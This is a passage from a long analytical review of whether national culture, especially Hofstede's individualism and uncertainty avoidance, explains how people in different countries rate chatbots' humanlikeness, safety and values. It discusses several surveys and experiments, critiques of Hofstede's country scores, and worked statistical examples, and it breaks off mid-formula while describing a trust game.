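In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), Americans from the second platform disagreed with one another about as much as Indians from the first, so recruitment may matter as much as country. The evidence for this is weak, because only 24 raters came from the second platform and the overall difference between platforms was not statistically significant, while the differences between countries and between men and women were. The researchers balanced these raters by gender and country but not by age, so the contrast between countries may partly reflect age. The figures also measure agreement within each group, not whether Indians found the replies more or less safe than Americans did.

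Nineteen raters judged the conversations again four months later. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Neither country nor any personal trait can predict the part of a rating that changes when the same person rates again.

### Trust in institutions

Everyone in a one-country study has the same country score, so that score cannot explain why their ratings differ. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. On five-point agreement scales, they measured trust in the abilities of DeepSeek and ChatGPT, emotional trust in each, and trust in the government's handling of AI. In the table, low and high institutional trust mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

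| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in abilities, low institutional trust | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Trust in abilities, high institutional trust | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Emotional trust, low institutional trust | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Emotional trust, high institutional trust | 3.68 | 3.25 |

Overall, DeepSeek scored higher than ChatGPT by 0.13 standard deviations on trust in abilities and 0.38 on emotional trust, but most of this difference came from people who trusted institutions. These people also rated ChatGPT higher than other participants did, so people in a country with more trust in institutions might rate chatbots higher in general. A tendency to agree with statements could explain why they rated both chatbots higher, but it explains less well why the increase was larger for DeepSeek.

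National pride could make people favour both their government and a Chinese chatbot, so the survey does not show that institutional trust caused DeepSeek's lead. Many participants were students, and ChatGPT users in China are an unusual group because they must get around restrictions to use it. Still, the result suggests that a comparison between China and another country could depend on which chatbot researchers choose.

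### The language of the conversation

In *When AI feels more human*, Armagan-Bogatekin (2026) had the same 33 Turkish speakers, all with good English, chat with ChatGPT for about five minutes in each language and then give interviews. They mentioned an emotional connection 119 times for Turkish and 29 times for English. They described ChatGPT as intelligent or efficient 46 times for Turkish and 159 times for English.

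In interviews, a Turkish sample described the same chatbot as warmer but less competent in Turkish than in English. Language alone may explain the difference, since the participants' nationality and values did not change between the two conversations. However, everyone used Turkish first, and the Turkish conversation was about stress over a deadline, which invites more sympathy than motivation, the topic of the English one. The study also counted interview remarks, not ratings.

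Participants with weaker English described ChatGPT as human more often (a correlation of −0.55 with proficiency), although Armagan-Bogatekin tested several correlations in a small sample without correcting for multiple comparisons. Users' language skills could therefore affect ratings even when everyone uses English, as in PRISM. The chatbot's language skills also matter. Armagan-Bogatekin cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT scored only 49.4% on common-sense reasoning in Turkish. Newer models may do better, but one participant still complained that ChatGPT sounded less warm in Turkish than in English, where it used natural slang.

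### Circumstances that culture helps to create

Some of these circumstances may themselves be products of culture. In PRISM, Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region did. When Yao and colleagues asked participants to choose situations that revealed their culture's values, Singaporeans chose religious ones about 2 percentage points more often than the four-culture average. People also learn whether to trust institutions partly from their society. If culture affects ratings through such trust, comparing people with equal trust rules out trust as a rival explanation but also removes part of culture's effect.

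Saakyan and colleagues found that cultural zone still improved prediction in six of the eight data sets after they accounted for demographic traits. They also estimate that roughly 10% of items would wrongly pass as safe without enough cultural variety among the raters, so a small average effect can hide serious disagreement about particular responses. But they did not adjust for income or language skills across the data sets, and either could explain the differences between zones.

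The argument gives less support to individualism and uncertainty avoidance. Before attributing the effects of topics or institutional trust to these dimensions, researchers would need to show that the dimensions predict which topics people raise and how much they trust institutions. Other circumstances, such as how many students join an online panel or how much Turkish text a company uses in training, have little to do with values. If a company improved its chatbot's Turkish, ratings in Turkey could rise within months without any change in Turkish culture.

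## Do country scores describe the people who give the ratings?

Most of the evidence linking individualism and uncertainty avoidance to ratings relies on country scores rather than participants' own values. How well these scores represent participants' values depends on how similar people within a country are and whether the scores are accurate.

### When a pattern between countries reverses within them

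An invented example shows how treating country averages as facts about individuals, known as the ecological fallacy, can mislead. Nine people in three countries rate their own individualism from 1 to 10, then rate a chatbot on the same scale. Each cell gives individualism first and the chatbot rating second.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 3, 7 |
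| Country Q | 4, 5 | 5, 6 | 6, 7 | 5, 6 |
| Country R | 6, 4 | 7, 5 | 8, 6 | 7, 5 |

Across the three country averages, ratings fall by half a point for each extra point of individualism (r = −1), but within each country they rise by a full point (r = 1). The most individualist person in every country likes the chatbot best, yet a researcher with only the averages might conclude that individualists dislike it. Pooling all nine people still gives a negative correlation of −0.32.

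This can happen whenever something else about a country raises or lowers everyone's ratings. In this example, a person's rating equals their individualism plus 4 in country P, plus 1 in country Q and minus 2 in country R. The extra points in P could come from politeness, or from a chatbot that works better in the local language.

Research on automated systems offers weak evidence of such a reversal. People in individualist countries wrote somewhat more critical app reviews and posts about ChatGPT, but among Gupta and colleagues' American participants, collectivists more readily questioned an automated decision. These studies covered different products and kinds of criticism, so they don't establish a reversal, though both results could be true.

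A dimension that describes countries may not exist among individuals. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) describes 14 questions that Michael Minkov, a former collaborator of Hofstede's, used to compare nations. The national averages formed two dimensions, one of which was individualism. When Minkov and others analyzed individual Americans' answers to the same questions, they found four dimensions, none of which matched individualism. For example, a country may have many strictly religious people and many people who like to be the boss, but they need not be the same people.

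Researchers can still impose the national pattern on individuals by scoring them with a formula derived from country data. *What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people* did this for 44,000 people in 54 countries. The country averages of the personal individualism scores correlated at 0.98 with the original country scores. But a formula that only weights and adds answers gives the same result whether researchers average before or after applying it, so the high correlation doesn't show that individualism is a real dimension of people's personal values.

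### How much people differ within a country

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that measured Hofstede's four original dimensions. Between 16% and 21% of the variation in values lay between countries, and the rest lay within them. Each data point was the average of a sample, so these figures leave out differences among people in the same sample. Including those differences should make the share between countries smaller.

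Hofstede found that country accounted for only 4.2% of the variation in IBM employees' answers. Answers to single questions contain a lot of random error, which lowers this figure, so country probably accounts for between 4% and 20% of the variation in people's underlying values.

Suppose one country's average individualism is one standard deviation above the mean of all country averages, and another's is one standard deviation below it. If personal values follow a bell curve and 20% of the variation lies between countries, a random person from the first country will be more individualist than a random person from the second 76% of the time. If the share is 4.2%, this falls to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

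Occupation was more informative than country in some of these comparisons. For example, seven occupational groups accounted for more of the variation in individualism than 32 countries and regions. Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to a Shanghai lawyer's than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. Online panels used in chatbot studies may attract similar people everywhere. If most participants are students and office workers, two national samples may differ less in values than the country scores imply.

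Taras and colleagues also conclude that economic freedom, corruption and similar conditions distinguish cultural groups better than country does. But they measured these conditions country by country, so their result suggests that wealth and institutions may explain national differences in values, not that countries are irrelevant.

### Country and social background in Europe

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, found a larger role for country, although they studied agreement with AI models rather than ratings of them. They took 50,116 people's answers to questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. They then put the same questions to ten AI models and calculated how close each person's answers were to each model's:

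agreement = 1 − (distance between the answers / number of possible answers)

If a person picks 2 on a five-point question and the model picks 4, the person scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The researchers averaged each person's scores over all the questions and tested how well they could predict this average from country and from 15 personal characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion.

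Country alone accounted for between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the AI model, which was at least as much as all 15 characteristics together. Combining the two improved the predictions considerably. Differences in social make-up explained little of the gap between countries. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country roughly the same mix of people, the spread of the national averages shrank by at most 15% for any model.

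When the analysis used only 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained much less of the variation for six of the ten models, both in absolute terms and relative to the personal characteristics. The full set also covered gay rights, European unification and climate change, on which national politics and media may influence people's opinions. The narrower set is the closer comparison because Hofstede's dimensions are supposed to capture values. A person's country may therefore be a better guide to their political opinions than to the values that are supposed to affect their chatbot ratings.

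### The quality of the published scores

In 2002, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney questioned whether nations are meaningful cultural units and whether employees of one company could represent them. Hofstede replied that nations are usually the only units available for comparison. He also stressed that samples should be matched, for example by comparing people with similar jobs.

Matched samples represent some countries better than others. Komisarof and Akaliyski point out that middle-class employees are close to the average person in France but belong to roughly the top 5% in India. This may matter less for chatbot ratings than for claims about all Indians, because people who rate chatbots online are often educated too. The age of the data is a bigger problem. IBM surveyed its staff between 1967 and 1973, so nearly all of them had retired before ChatGPT appeared. Hofstede assumed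 that countries would keep their relative positions as they changed, but newer data can contradict this.

Some scores also rest on much less evidence than others. Ten countries that Hofstede added in 2001 had between 56 and 132 respondents each, and he based some other countries' scores on experts' estimates instead of surveys.

A researcher who collects new data with the 2013 questionnaire may not get a better measure. Gerlach and Eriksson gave its individualism questions to 22,863 people in 57 countries and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the questions on a scale go together. For k questions with an average correlation of r, the formula is

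alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70, which a four-question scale reaches if the average correlation between its questions is about 0.37. The individualism scale had an alpha of 0.04, so its average correlation was about 0.01. Knowing a country's position on one question would therefore barely help predict its position on the others.

The resulting country scores correlated at only 0.23 with the published ones. Hofstede had suggested that poorly matched samples could explain similar results with the 1994 version of his questionnaire. But when Gerlach and Eriksson analyzed only female students aged 18 to 28, the alpha was only 0.13. This is strong evidence against the 2013 scale but weaker evidence against the published scores, because those come mainly from the original questionnaire, whose six individualism questions had an alpha of 0.77.

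### Doubts about uncertainty avoidance

Uncertainty avoidance has weaker support than individualism. Minkov concluded that its questions do not form a consistent scale and that newer data do not reproduce the dimension, and he recommends dropping it. Gerlach and Eriksson cite his failure to replicate it across 47 countries but did not test it themselves. Part of Minkov's case is that he found no equivalent in the World Values Survey, but this may only reflect which questions are in that survey.

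Researchers can't easily settle the matter by using another measure of uncertainty avoidance. GLOBE, a large international study of leadership and culture, scores societies both on how much they avoid uncertainty and on how much their members think they should. Jang, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, cite a correlation of only 0.28 between Hofstede's scores and GLOBE's "should" scores, which means the two sets share about 8% of their variation.

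The measures differ because Hofstede built his around the question about feeling nervous or tense, as *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility* recounts, whereas GLOBE's concerns rules. People who find ambiguity stressful may be uneasy with a chatbot that answers the same question differently each time, while people who want clear rules may not mind as long as the company says what the chatbot may be used for and who is responsible for mistakes. A study that finds no effect with one set of scores therefore provides little evidence about the other.

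### The 2023 revision of individualism

The Culture Factor adopted Minkov's individualism scores in October 2023. Minkov had surveyed more than 55,000 people in 2015, and he and a colleague later used the World Values Survey to add countries. The old and new scores correlate at 0.75, but some countries' scores changed a lot. The United States and Japan show how much the change can matter. The last two columns of the table apply the invented formula from the earlier discussion of trust, in which the correlation between humanlikeness and trust equals 0.68 − 0.004 × individualism.

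| | Hofstede's score | Revised score | Predicted correlation, Hofstede's score | Predicted correlation, revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Japan | 46 | 62 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Based on Hofstede's scores, we would expect humanlikeness to matter much more for trust in Japan than in the United States, but based on the revised scores, we would expect almost no difference. If the revised scores are right, a comparison of Americans and Japanese, such as Mueller, Kelleher and Ibuki's experiments with online agents, would be a poor test of individualism.

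The revised individualism scores also fit Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' chatbot ratings better than Hofstede's do. Participants in Japan, South Korea, the United States and Germany gave lower humanlikeness ratings than participants in India, Nigeria and Egypt. Hofstede's scores do not fit this pattern well because they rate South Korea (18) and Japan (46) as less individualist than India (48). The revised scores move East Asian countries towards the individualist end and put African, Middle Eastern and South Asian countries at the collectivist end. But these scores also correlate at 0.70 or more with national income per person, so the better fit could equally reflect wealth.

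Hofstede's son disputes the new scores in *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool*. He argues that few observers would call Japan more individualist than the United States, and that Minkov's individualism is a different concept with the same name. Minkov's questions do differ considerably from Hofstede's, which were about work. Minkov's 2015 survey asked about obeying rules, religious observance, wanting fame and arriving on time. For the 47 countries added later, the scores depend on whether people think homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified. These topics are not obviously more relevant to chatbot ratings than Hofstede's questions were.

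Still, Japan's position does not depend on Minkov's questions alone. Komisarof and Akaliyski, who disagree with each other about Japan, list several other international measures on which it scores close to the United States. *Individualism–Collectivism* (Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Hofstede overstated individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia. The University of Sussex's *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* puts these overstatements at 27 and 22 points, respectively.

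Minkov is one of that paper's authors, but the comparison includes measures by other researchers. In the paper's online supplementary materials, Hofstede's scores correlate at 0.70 to 0.79 with four other measures across 37 countries, while those four correlate with one another at 0.81 to 0.92. Hofstede's scores therefore differ most from the rest, though they still rank many countries similarly.

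### Scores meant for societies

Much of this criticism concerns a use that Hofstede never intended. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024) distinguish research on how culture shapes individual psychology from Hofstede's tradition, which studies differences between societies. If average chatbot ratings in 60 countries fell steadily as the countries' individualism scores rose, that would be a valid finding about societies, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that individualist people give lower ratings.

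Defenders can also point out that individualist countries tend to have less corruption and more democracy, and that Minkov's individualism scores predict the rule of law and political freedom better than Hofstede's. Hofstede wrote that dimensions "have to prove their usefulness by their ability to explain and predict behavior", and was willing to drop any that stopped doing this. By that standard, individualism is useful for comparing institutions, but this doesn't make it useful for explaining chatbot ratings. Hofstede's son also warns against using country scores without examining more immediate causes, such as a country's recent history.

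Jang and colleagues offer a better reason to use country scores in research on individuals. A society's values may affect people who do not share them, because they still live with its customs and expectations. An individualist employee in a collectivist country may benefit more from colleagues' support than from control over their work, because support is easier to get there and managers reward people for using it.

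The researchers tested this idea with surveys of full-time workers, using Hofstede's scores for 27 countries. Both individualism and uncertainty avoidance changed how strongly some working conditions, such as clear goals and a say in decisions, were linked to job satisfaction or plans to quit. The result held whether or not the researchers adjusted for national income and the samples' average age, gender and education.

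Something similar could happen with chatbots. Someone with independent values who works among people who expect warm, indirect replies might come to expect them from a chatbot too. In that case, the country score would describe the rater's surroundings and should help predict ratings even among people with the same personal values.

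## Do people in different countries choose different values in chatbot answers?

If national values shape ratings, people in different countries should prefer answers that express different values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far, a forced-choice study of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

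### Sixty everyday prompts

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country, matching the national population on age, gender, education and region (and race in the United States). The researchers put together 60 everyday chatbot prompts, such as requests for a travel plan, a wedding toast or help with a flat tyre.

For each prompt, the researchers had the AI model Llama 3.3 write several short answers that took different positions on one value dimension. They kept three, usually one for each end of the dimension and a balanced one. They added a default answer, which the same model gave when asked only for a short answer. The table paraphrases three of these sets, without the defaults.

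| Prompt | One end | Balanced | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should an unmarried couple who live together handle money? | Keep finances separate (individualist) | Have separate and joint accounts | Pool everything (collectivist) |
| Help me talk to my mom | Show respect and avoid arguing (traditional) | Be honest but respect her views | Treat it as a problem to analyze together (secular-rational) |
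| What should I have for dinner? | Something quick and filling, such as pasta (survival) | Something healthy and tasty, such as lentil soup | Express yourself: which cuisine do you crave? (self-expression) |

Of the 60 sets, 18 varied from traditional to secular-rational values and 24 from survival to self-expression values, the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. Another 15 concerned individualism and three concerned gender roles. Each participant saw 20 randomly chosen sets and picked one response from each. Professionals translated the English originals into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Half of the Indian participants read Hindi and half read English, according to their preference.

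### Similar scores in all five countries

Zhang and colleagues scored each participant on both Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. On the first, they counted a traditional choice as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational one as 1. They scored the second the same way, from survival (0) to self-expression (1). The main analysis left out prompts where the participant picked the default.

Suppose a participant sees six sets on the traditional to secular-rational dimension and picks the default twice. Her other choices are secular-rational, balanced, traditional and secular-rational, so her score is

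(1 + 0.5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.625

which is slightly on the secular-rational side.

In all five countries, scores were centred near 0.5 and varied widely from person to person. Many people leaned towards traditional values and many towards secular-rational ones, and people were also split between survival and self-expression values. But the distributions looked similar across countries, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions did not explain differences between countries for these prompts.

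The wide variation within countries is less informative than it looks, because each score is based on so few choices. On average, a participant saw six sets on the traditional to secular-rational dimension, and Americans picked the default 61% of the time, which would leave two or three choices to score. If people with no preference picked three responses at random, 37% of them would score above 0.5, 37% would score below it, and 26% would score exactly 0.5. Zhang and colleagues don't report splitting each person's choices in half to see whether the two halves agree, which could help separate stable preferences from chance.

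National averages don't have this problem. Even in the United States, the survey would have produced about 7,000 scored choices on this dimension, enough to estimate the average to within about 0.01. The researchers chart the distributions without giving figures for the gaps between countries, so small gaps may exist, but chance is unlikely to have hidden a large one.

### Why the countries might look alike

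Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked alike because the prompts were not political. Inglehart and Welzel derived their dimensions from questions about the importance of God, national pride, and whether abortion or homosexuality can be justified. Someone's views on abortion may have little to do with whether they want pasta or lentil soup. This explanation fits the European survey described earlier, in which country predicted people's opinions on a mix of political and social questions better than it predicted their basic values. But it is untested, because Zhang and colleagues' survey included no political prompts for comparison.

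The responses also differed in practical detail, not only in values. Of the three value-based responses about the flat tyre, one promises a step-by-step guide, one offers to walk the user through the steps, and one calls the job a chance for a deeper connection with the car, but none explains how to change the tyre. Only the default response mentions loosening the nuts and raising the car with a jack. If people choose mainly by usefulness, as participants' feedback in PRISM suggested, they may hardly consider the values.

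Some participants may not have noticed the values. Zhang and colleagues gave another AI model pairs of these responses, explained the dimension, and asked which one in each pair was more secular-rational. The model disagreed with the researchers' labels on 16% to 20% of the pairs, depending on the language. Participants got no such explanation, and a value is less able to influence their choice if it is hard to spot.

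Ordinary chatbot answers give people an even narrower choice of values. When the researchers drew four answers to the same prompt from a single model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one was survival-oriented 30% of the time. When they asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

Studies may find little effect of nationality in existing ratings because the rated responses are too similar. Zhang and colleagues simulated a rater who always prefers the more traditional response and trained models on this rater's choices. The trained models gave a more traditional answer than their untrained versions in only 53% to 59% of comparisons when the rater chose among PRISM's original responses, but in 70% to 83% when the responses were deliberately diverse. Even a rater with extreme values would therefore have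 little effect on models trained with PRISM's responses. Similar responses may also explain why Oh and colleagues gained little by fitting reward models to single countries.

### The gap in default responses

The countries did differ in how often people chose the default. The table sets these figures beside Hofstede's published country scores.

| | Chose the default | Individualism | Uncertainty avoidance |
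|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 91 | 46 |
| Italy | 53% | 76 | 75 |
| France | 51% | 71 | 86 |
| Brazil | 45% | 38 | 76 |
| India | 35% | 48 | 40 |

People in every country chose the default more often than the 25% expected from random picking. Across the five countries, its popularity correlates at 0.86 with individualism and at 0.20 with uncertainty avoidance. But with so few countries, chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as 0.86 about 6% of the time, and nobody predicted the pattern in advance. National income also fits the pattern at least as well as individualism does, since Brazil is richer than India and chose the default more often, despite its lower individualism score.

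Careless answering could account for part of the gap. Suppose attentive people everywhere choose the default 61% of the time and careless people pick at random. If a is the share of attentive answers in India, then

0.61 × a + 0.25 × (1 − a) = 0.35

which gives a = 0.28. Nearly three quarters of Indian answers would have to be careless to explain the whole gap, which is hard to believe, but a smaller share could explain some of it. The order of the responses could also matter if people tend to pick the first or last one, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they shuffled them.

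Language is another possible cause. Americans read the original English, and most of the others read translations, which may have made a clear default answer sound less natural. If translation were the main reason, Indians who read English should have chosen the default about as often as Americans. The survey data could be used to check this, but the published results do not separate Indians who read English from those who read Hindi. Even that comparison would not settle the question, because the English readers chose English themselves and probably differ from the Hindi readers in education and income.

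Some of the content is also very American. One user asks whether it is still okay to wear white in winter, and the default answer is that the rule against wearing white after Labor Day is a myth. That helps someone who grew up with the rule, but it is puzzling if you have never heard of it.

Finally, values could be responsible. According to the researchers' labels, the default was secular-rational in at least 13 of the 18 sets on that dimension, so people with traditional values had a reason to avoid it. One might expect such people to choose the traditional response instead, which would have lowered India's average. But leaving out the default can hide a difference of this kind, as an invented example shows:

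| | Default | Secular-rational | Traditional | Score without the default | Secular-rational share, counting the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Country B | 36 | 32 | 32 | 0.5 | 68% |

The countries look identical by the first measure and 12 percentage points apart by the second. The second is fairer if people chose the default for its outlook, and the first is fairer if they chose it because it answered the question best. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with the default included, scores moved towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values. They attribute the shift to participants often having two self-expression responses to choose from. They don't report whether the differences between countries grew.

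### What the survey could say about individualism

There were 15 sets on individualism, and each participant saw about five of them. If people chose the default as often on these sets as on the rest, that leaves roughly 6,000 scored choices in the United States and 10,000 in India, plenty for a comparison. But the published analysis covers only the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

The researchers focused on those dimensions because they best distinguished one person's preferences from another's in an exploratory study with about 200 people per country. This is slight evidence against a large national gap in individualism, since such a gap would also have made individuals differ. However, each person in that study judged only ten sets of responses, and the samples were not representative.

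The similar scores on self-expression are also indirect evidence against a large gap. Several of the self-expression responses praise individuality outright, including one that recommends a wardrobe reflecting the user's "true self". If people in individualist countries liked such answers much more, Americans should have scored higher on self-expression than Brazilians and Indians.

A direct analysis would have to account for sets in which some responses don't answer the question. When a user asks how many Grammy awards Taylor Swift has, the individualist response gives a number, but the collectivist one only credits her producers and songwriters. When a user asks who the greatest basketball player is, the collectivist response declines to name anyone. People who pick the individualist responses may simply want an answer. The question about a couple's money is a much better test, because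 all three responses give usable advice.

Three of the 15 sets contain two individualist responses and no balanced one, so even random choices would lean towards individualism. The default is also a problem, because the researchers classed it as individualist in six sets but as collectivist in only one. Suppose Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, regardless of the set, and both otherwise picked at random. Counting the default, 40% of choices in each country would be individualist, but only 17% of American choices would be collectivist, compared with 24% of Indian ones. Americans would look less collectivist even though values did not affect anyone's choices.

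No set was designed to test uncertainty avoidance. Some survival responses are related to it, such as a New York itinerary that keeps to well-known restaurants and avoids unfamiliar neighbourhoods. But these concern safety more than ambiguity, and they are advice about life, not examples of clear or vague answers. A proper test would offer the same advice in a confident version and a heavily qualified one. The same five countries would suit this test well, because France, Italy and Brazil all score far above the United States and India on uncertainty avoidance.

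### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues also released Community Alignment, a separate collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They chose among four responses at each turn of a conversation, and usually had many conversations. They explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons. Most of the responses came from prompts that asked the model for diverse values, so people could often choose between different values.

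The data include each person's country and preferred response but don't label the values in the responses. To study individualism, a researcher would first have to classify the responses, probably with an AI model, and check a sample by hand.

The participants were less representative than those in the survey. A data-labelling company recruited them, they all needed some English, and 74% of the Indians were aged 18 to 34. For each country, the researchers identified a subset with a more typical mix of age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance education.

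People in different countries may also have judged different answers. The model appears to have responded in the language of each conversation, and Zhang and colleagues found that some models express more traditional and survival-oriented values in Hindi than in English. If Hindi speakers chose traditional answers more often, it might only be because they were shown more of them. Comparing Americans with Indians who used English would reduce this problem if both groups saw the same responses.

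### Contested prompts

If the lack of political content explains why the five countries looked alike, differences should appear when people choose between answers on divisive subjects. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on such subjects. A language model wrote most of the responses to reflect different opinions on the ideal answer.

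In the example prompts from *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), one user asks whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, another asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, and a manager wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants also rated and suggested criteria for a good answer. For the polygyny question, some wanted the chatbot to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. Such disagreements are much closer to the subjects on which the World Values Survey finds national differences.

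OpenAI compared participants' rankings with those of an AI model that applied the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its chatbots should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Agreement was high on prompts about expressing uncertainty, the part of this evidence closest to uncertainty avoidance. This agreement suggests that many participants accepted a chatbot admitting what it does not know. But OpenAI did not break the results down by country, so they do not show whether people in countries with high uncertainty avoidance liked such answers less.

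Agreement with the AI model averaged 80%, but it could still vary widely between countries. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the other 18 countries had an average of about 37 participants each. If people in one of those countries agreed with the model only 50% of the time, the overall average would fall by about one percentage point. Participants also had to read English, which probably excluded many of the people whose views differ most from Americans'.

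OpenAI left "cultural divides" to future research but released the data, so others can look for them. Each prompt has too few raters to compare countries on it. Hitzig and colleagues report an average of about 17 raters per prompt, which is fewer than one from each country outside the United States. A researcher could combine all the prompts on a subject such as religion or gender, but with so few people per country, only large differences would be detectable.

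## Does the same chatbot earn different ratings in different countries?

The five-country survey asked people to choose between short written answers, with no conversation. In two experiments with 3,500 people in all, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had participants chat live with OpenAI's GPT-4o before judging it. They used the same version of the model in every country, told it to keep to everyday subjects such as food, and did not let it pretend to be human.

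### One chatbot in ten countries

The first experiment had 200 participants in the United States and 100 in each of nine other countries. Humanlikeness ratings averaged 3.98 out of 5 in one group of six countries and 3.29 in the other four, which is the gap described at the start. The table below lists both groups.

Participants in every country used the same model, GPT-4o, but they steered their own conversations, so the conversations differed. GPT-4o may also write more natural English than Korean. Language cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because Nigerians and Americans both chatted in English and still ended up in different groups.

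Experience with AI is also an unlikely cause, since frequent and infrequent users did not differ significantly in how humanlike they found the chatbot. Ratings did vary with age, rising to a peak at about 48, based on the published coefficients, and then falling. People of that age rated the chatbot roughly half a point higher than 20-year-olds did. But Nigeria, Egypt and India have much younger populations than Germany and Japan, so age gives no reason to expect higher ratings in those three countries.

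The samples were meant to represent each country's population, but the researchers removed about 30% of participants, mostly for failing an attention check. If careless answering is more common in some countries, the remaining samples may differ in ways unrelated to culture.

### How the groups compare with the country scores

The table lists the ten countries with Hofstede's original scores, as given in AFS-USA's *Hofstede's Dimension Values Around the World*. The figures for Nigeria and Egypt are his scores for West Africa and the Arab world. The middle column gives a newer individualism index covering personal freedom, tolerance and equality, from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies.

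| | Individualism (Hofstede) | Individualism (newer index) | Uncertainty avoidance (Hofstede) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Higher humanlikeness ratings** | | | |
| Indonesia | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Mexico | 30 | 48 | 82 |
| India | 48 | 39 | 40 |
| Nigeria | 20 | 32 | 54 |
| Egypt | 38 | 28 | 68 |
| Brazil | 38 | 52 | 76 |
| *Average* | 31 | 39 | 61 |
| **Lower humanlikeness ratings** | | | |
| United States | 91 | 62 | 46 |
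| Germany | 67 | 68 | 65 |
| Japan | 46 | 60 | 92 |
| South Korea | 18 | 48 | 85 |
| *Average* | 56 | 60 | 72 |

If individualism makes a chatbot seem less human, countries in the lower group should be more individualist than those in the higher group. Pairing each of the four countries in the lower group with each of the six in the higher group gives 24 comparisons. On Hofstede's scores, the country in the lower group is more individualist in 18 of them, compared with an average of 12 if scores were assigned at random. Five of the six exceptions involve South Korea, and the other pairs Japan with India, which scores slightly higher.

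The newer index correctly predicts 22 of the 24 pairs. It misses two because South Korea ties with Mexico and scores slightly less individualist than Brazil, but all of Japan's pairs are now correct. National wealth correctly predicts all 24 pairs, since the four countries with lower ratings are the four richest.

The revised scores that The Culture Factor now uses are especially hard to separate from wealth because Minkov and his co-authors based them on the main cultural differences between rich and developing countries (*A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension*, 2017).

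The prediction for uncertainty avoidance is less clear. People who dislike ambiguity might keep their distance from an unfamiliar program, but they might also find it easier to predict if they think of it as a person. If we expect lower humanlikeness ratings where uncertainty avoidance is high, the scores predict 16 pairs correctly. Japan and South Korea now fit perfectly, but the United States and Germany mostly do not. The United States and India are in different groups despite similar scores (46 and 40), as are South Korea and Mexico (85 and 82).

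Every country in the lower group scores at least 67 on individualism or at least 85 on uncertainty avoidance, and no country in the higher group does. This could mean that either dimension is enough to lower the ratings. But the pattern depends on a three-point gap in uncertainty avoidance between South Korea and Mexico, and a good fit is easy to find when two cut-offs can be chosen after seeing the results.

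Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tried a broader measure, cultural distance from the United States, which is based on how much people's answers to questions about their values and beliefs differ from Americans' answers. Humanlikeness ratings tended to rise with this distance (r = 0.52), but with only ten countries the correlation was not statistically significant. People in more distant countries also more often wanted a chatbot that was more humanlike than the one they had just used.

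### Four versions of the chatbot

The second experiment had 400 participants in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied two features of the chatbot and tested all four combinations (a two-by-two design).

The chatbot varied in presentation and sociability. The humanlike version had a human icon, a local first name, informal language with emojis, and replies of varying speed and length. The machine-like version had a robot icon and answered quickly, consistently and in a neutral tone. The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the other kept to facts and the task.

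About 600 people used each of the four versions and rated how humanlike it was on a five-point scale. The table shows how many points higher the other three versions scored than the plainest one.

| | Factual | Sociable |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like presentation | 0 (the comparison) | +0.181 |
| Humanlike presentation | +0.204 | +0.386 |

A two-by-two design can show whether one change makes the other more effective. Here the separate effects of the two changes add up to 0.385, almost exactly the effect of both together, so neither change seems to have strengthened or weakened the other.

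The changes did not increase trust in the sample as a whole. In the Trust Game, participants started with 100 points, which were worth money, and could send any number of them, x, to the chatbot. The researchers tripled this amount, and the chatbot decided how many points, y, to give back. A player therefore finished with

100 − x + y

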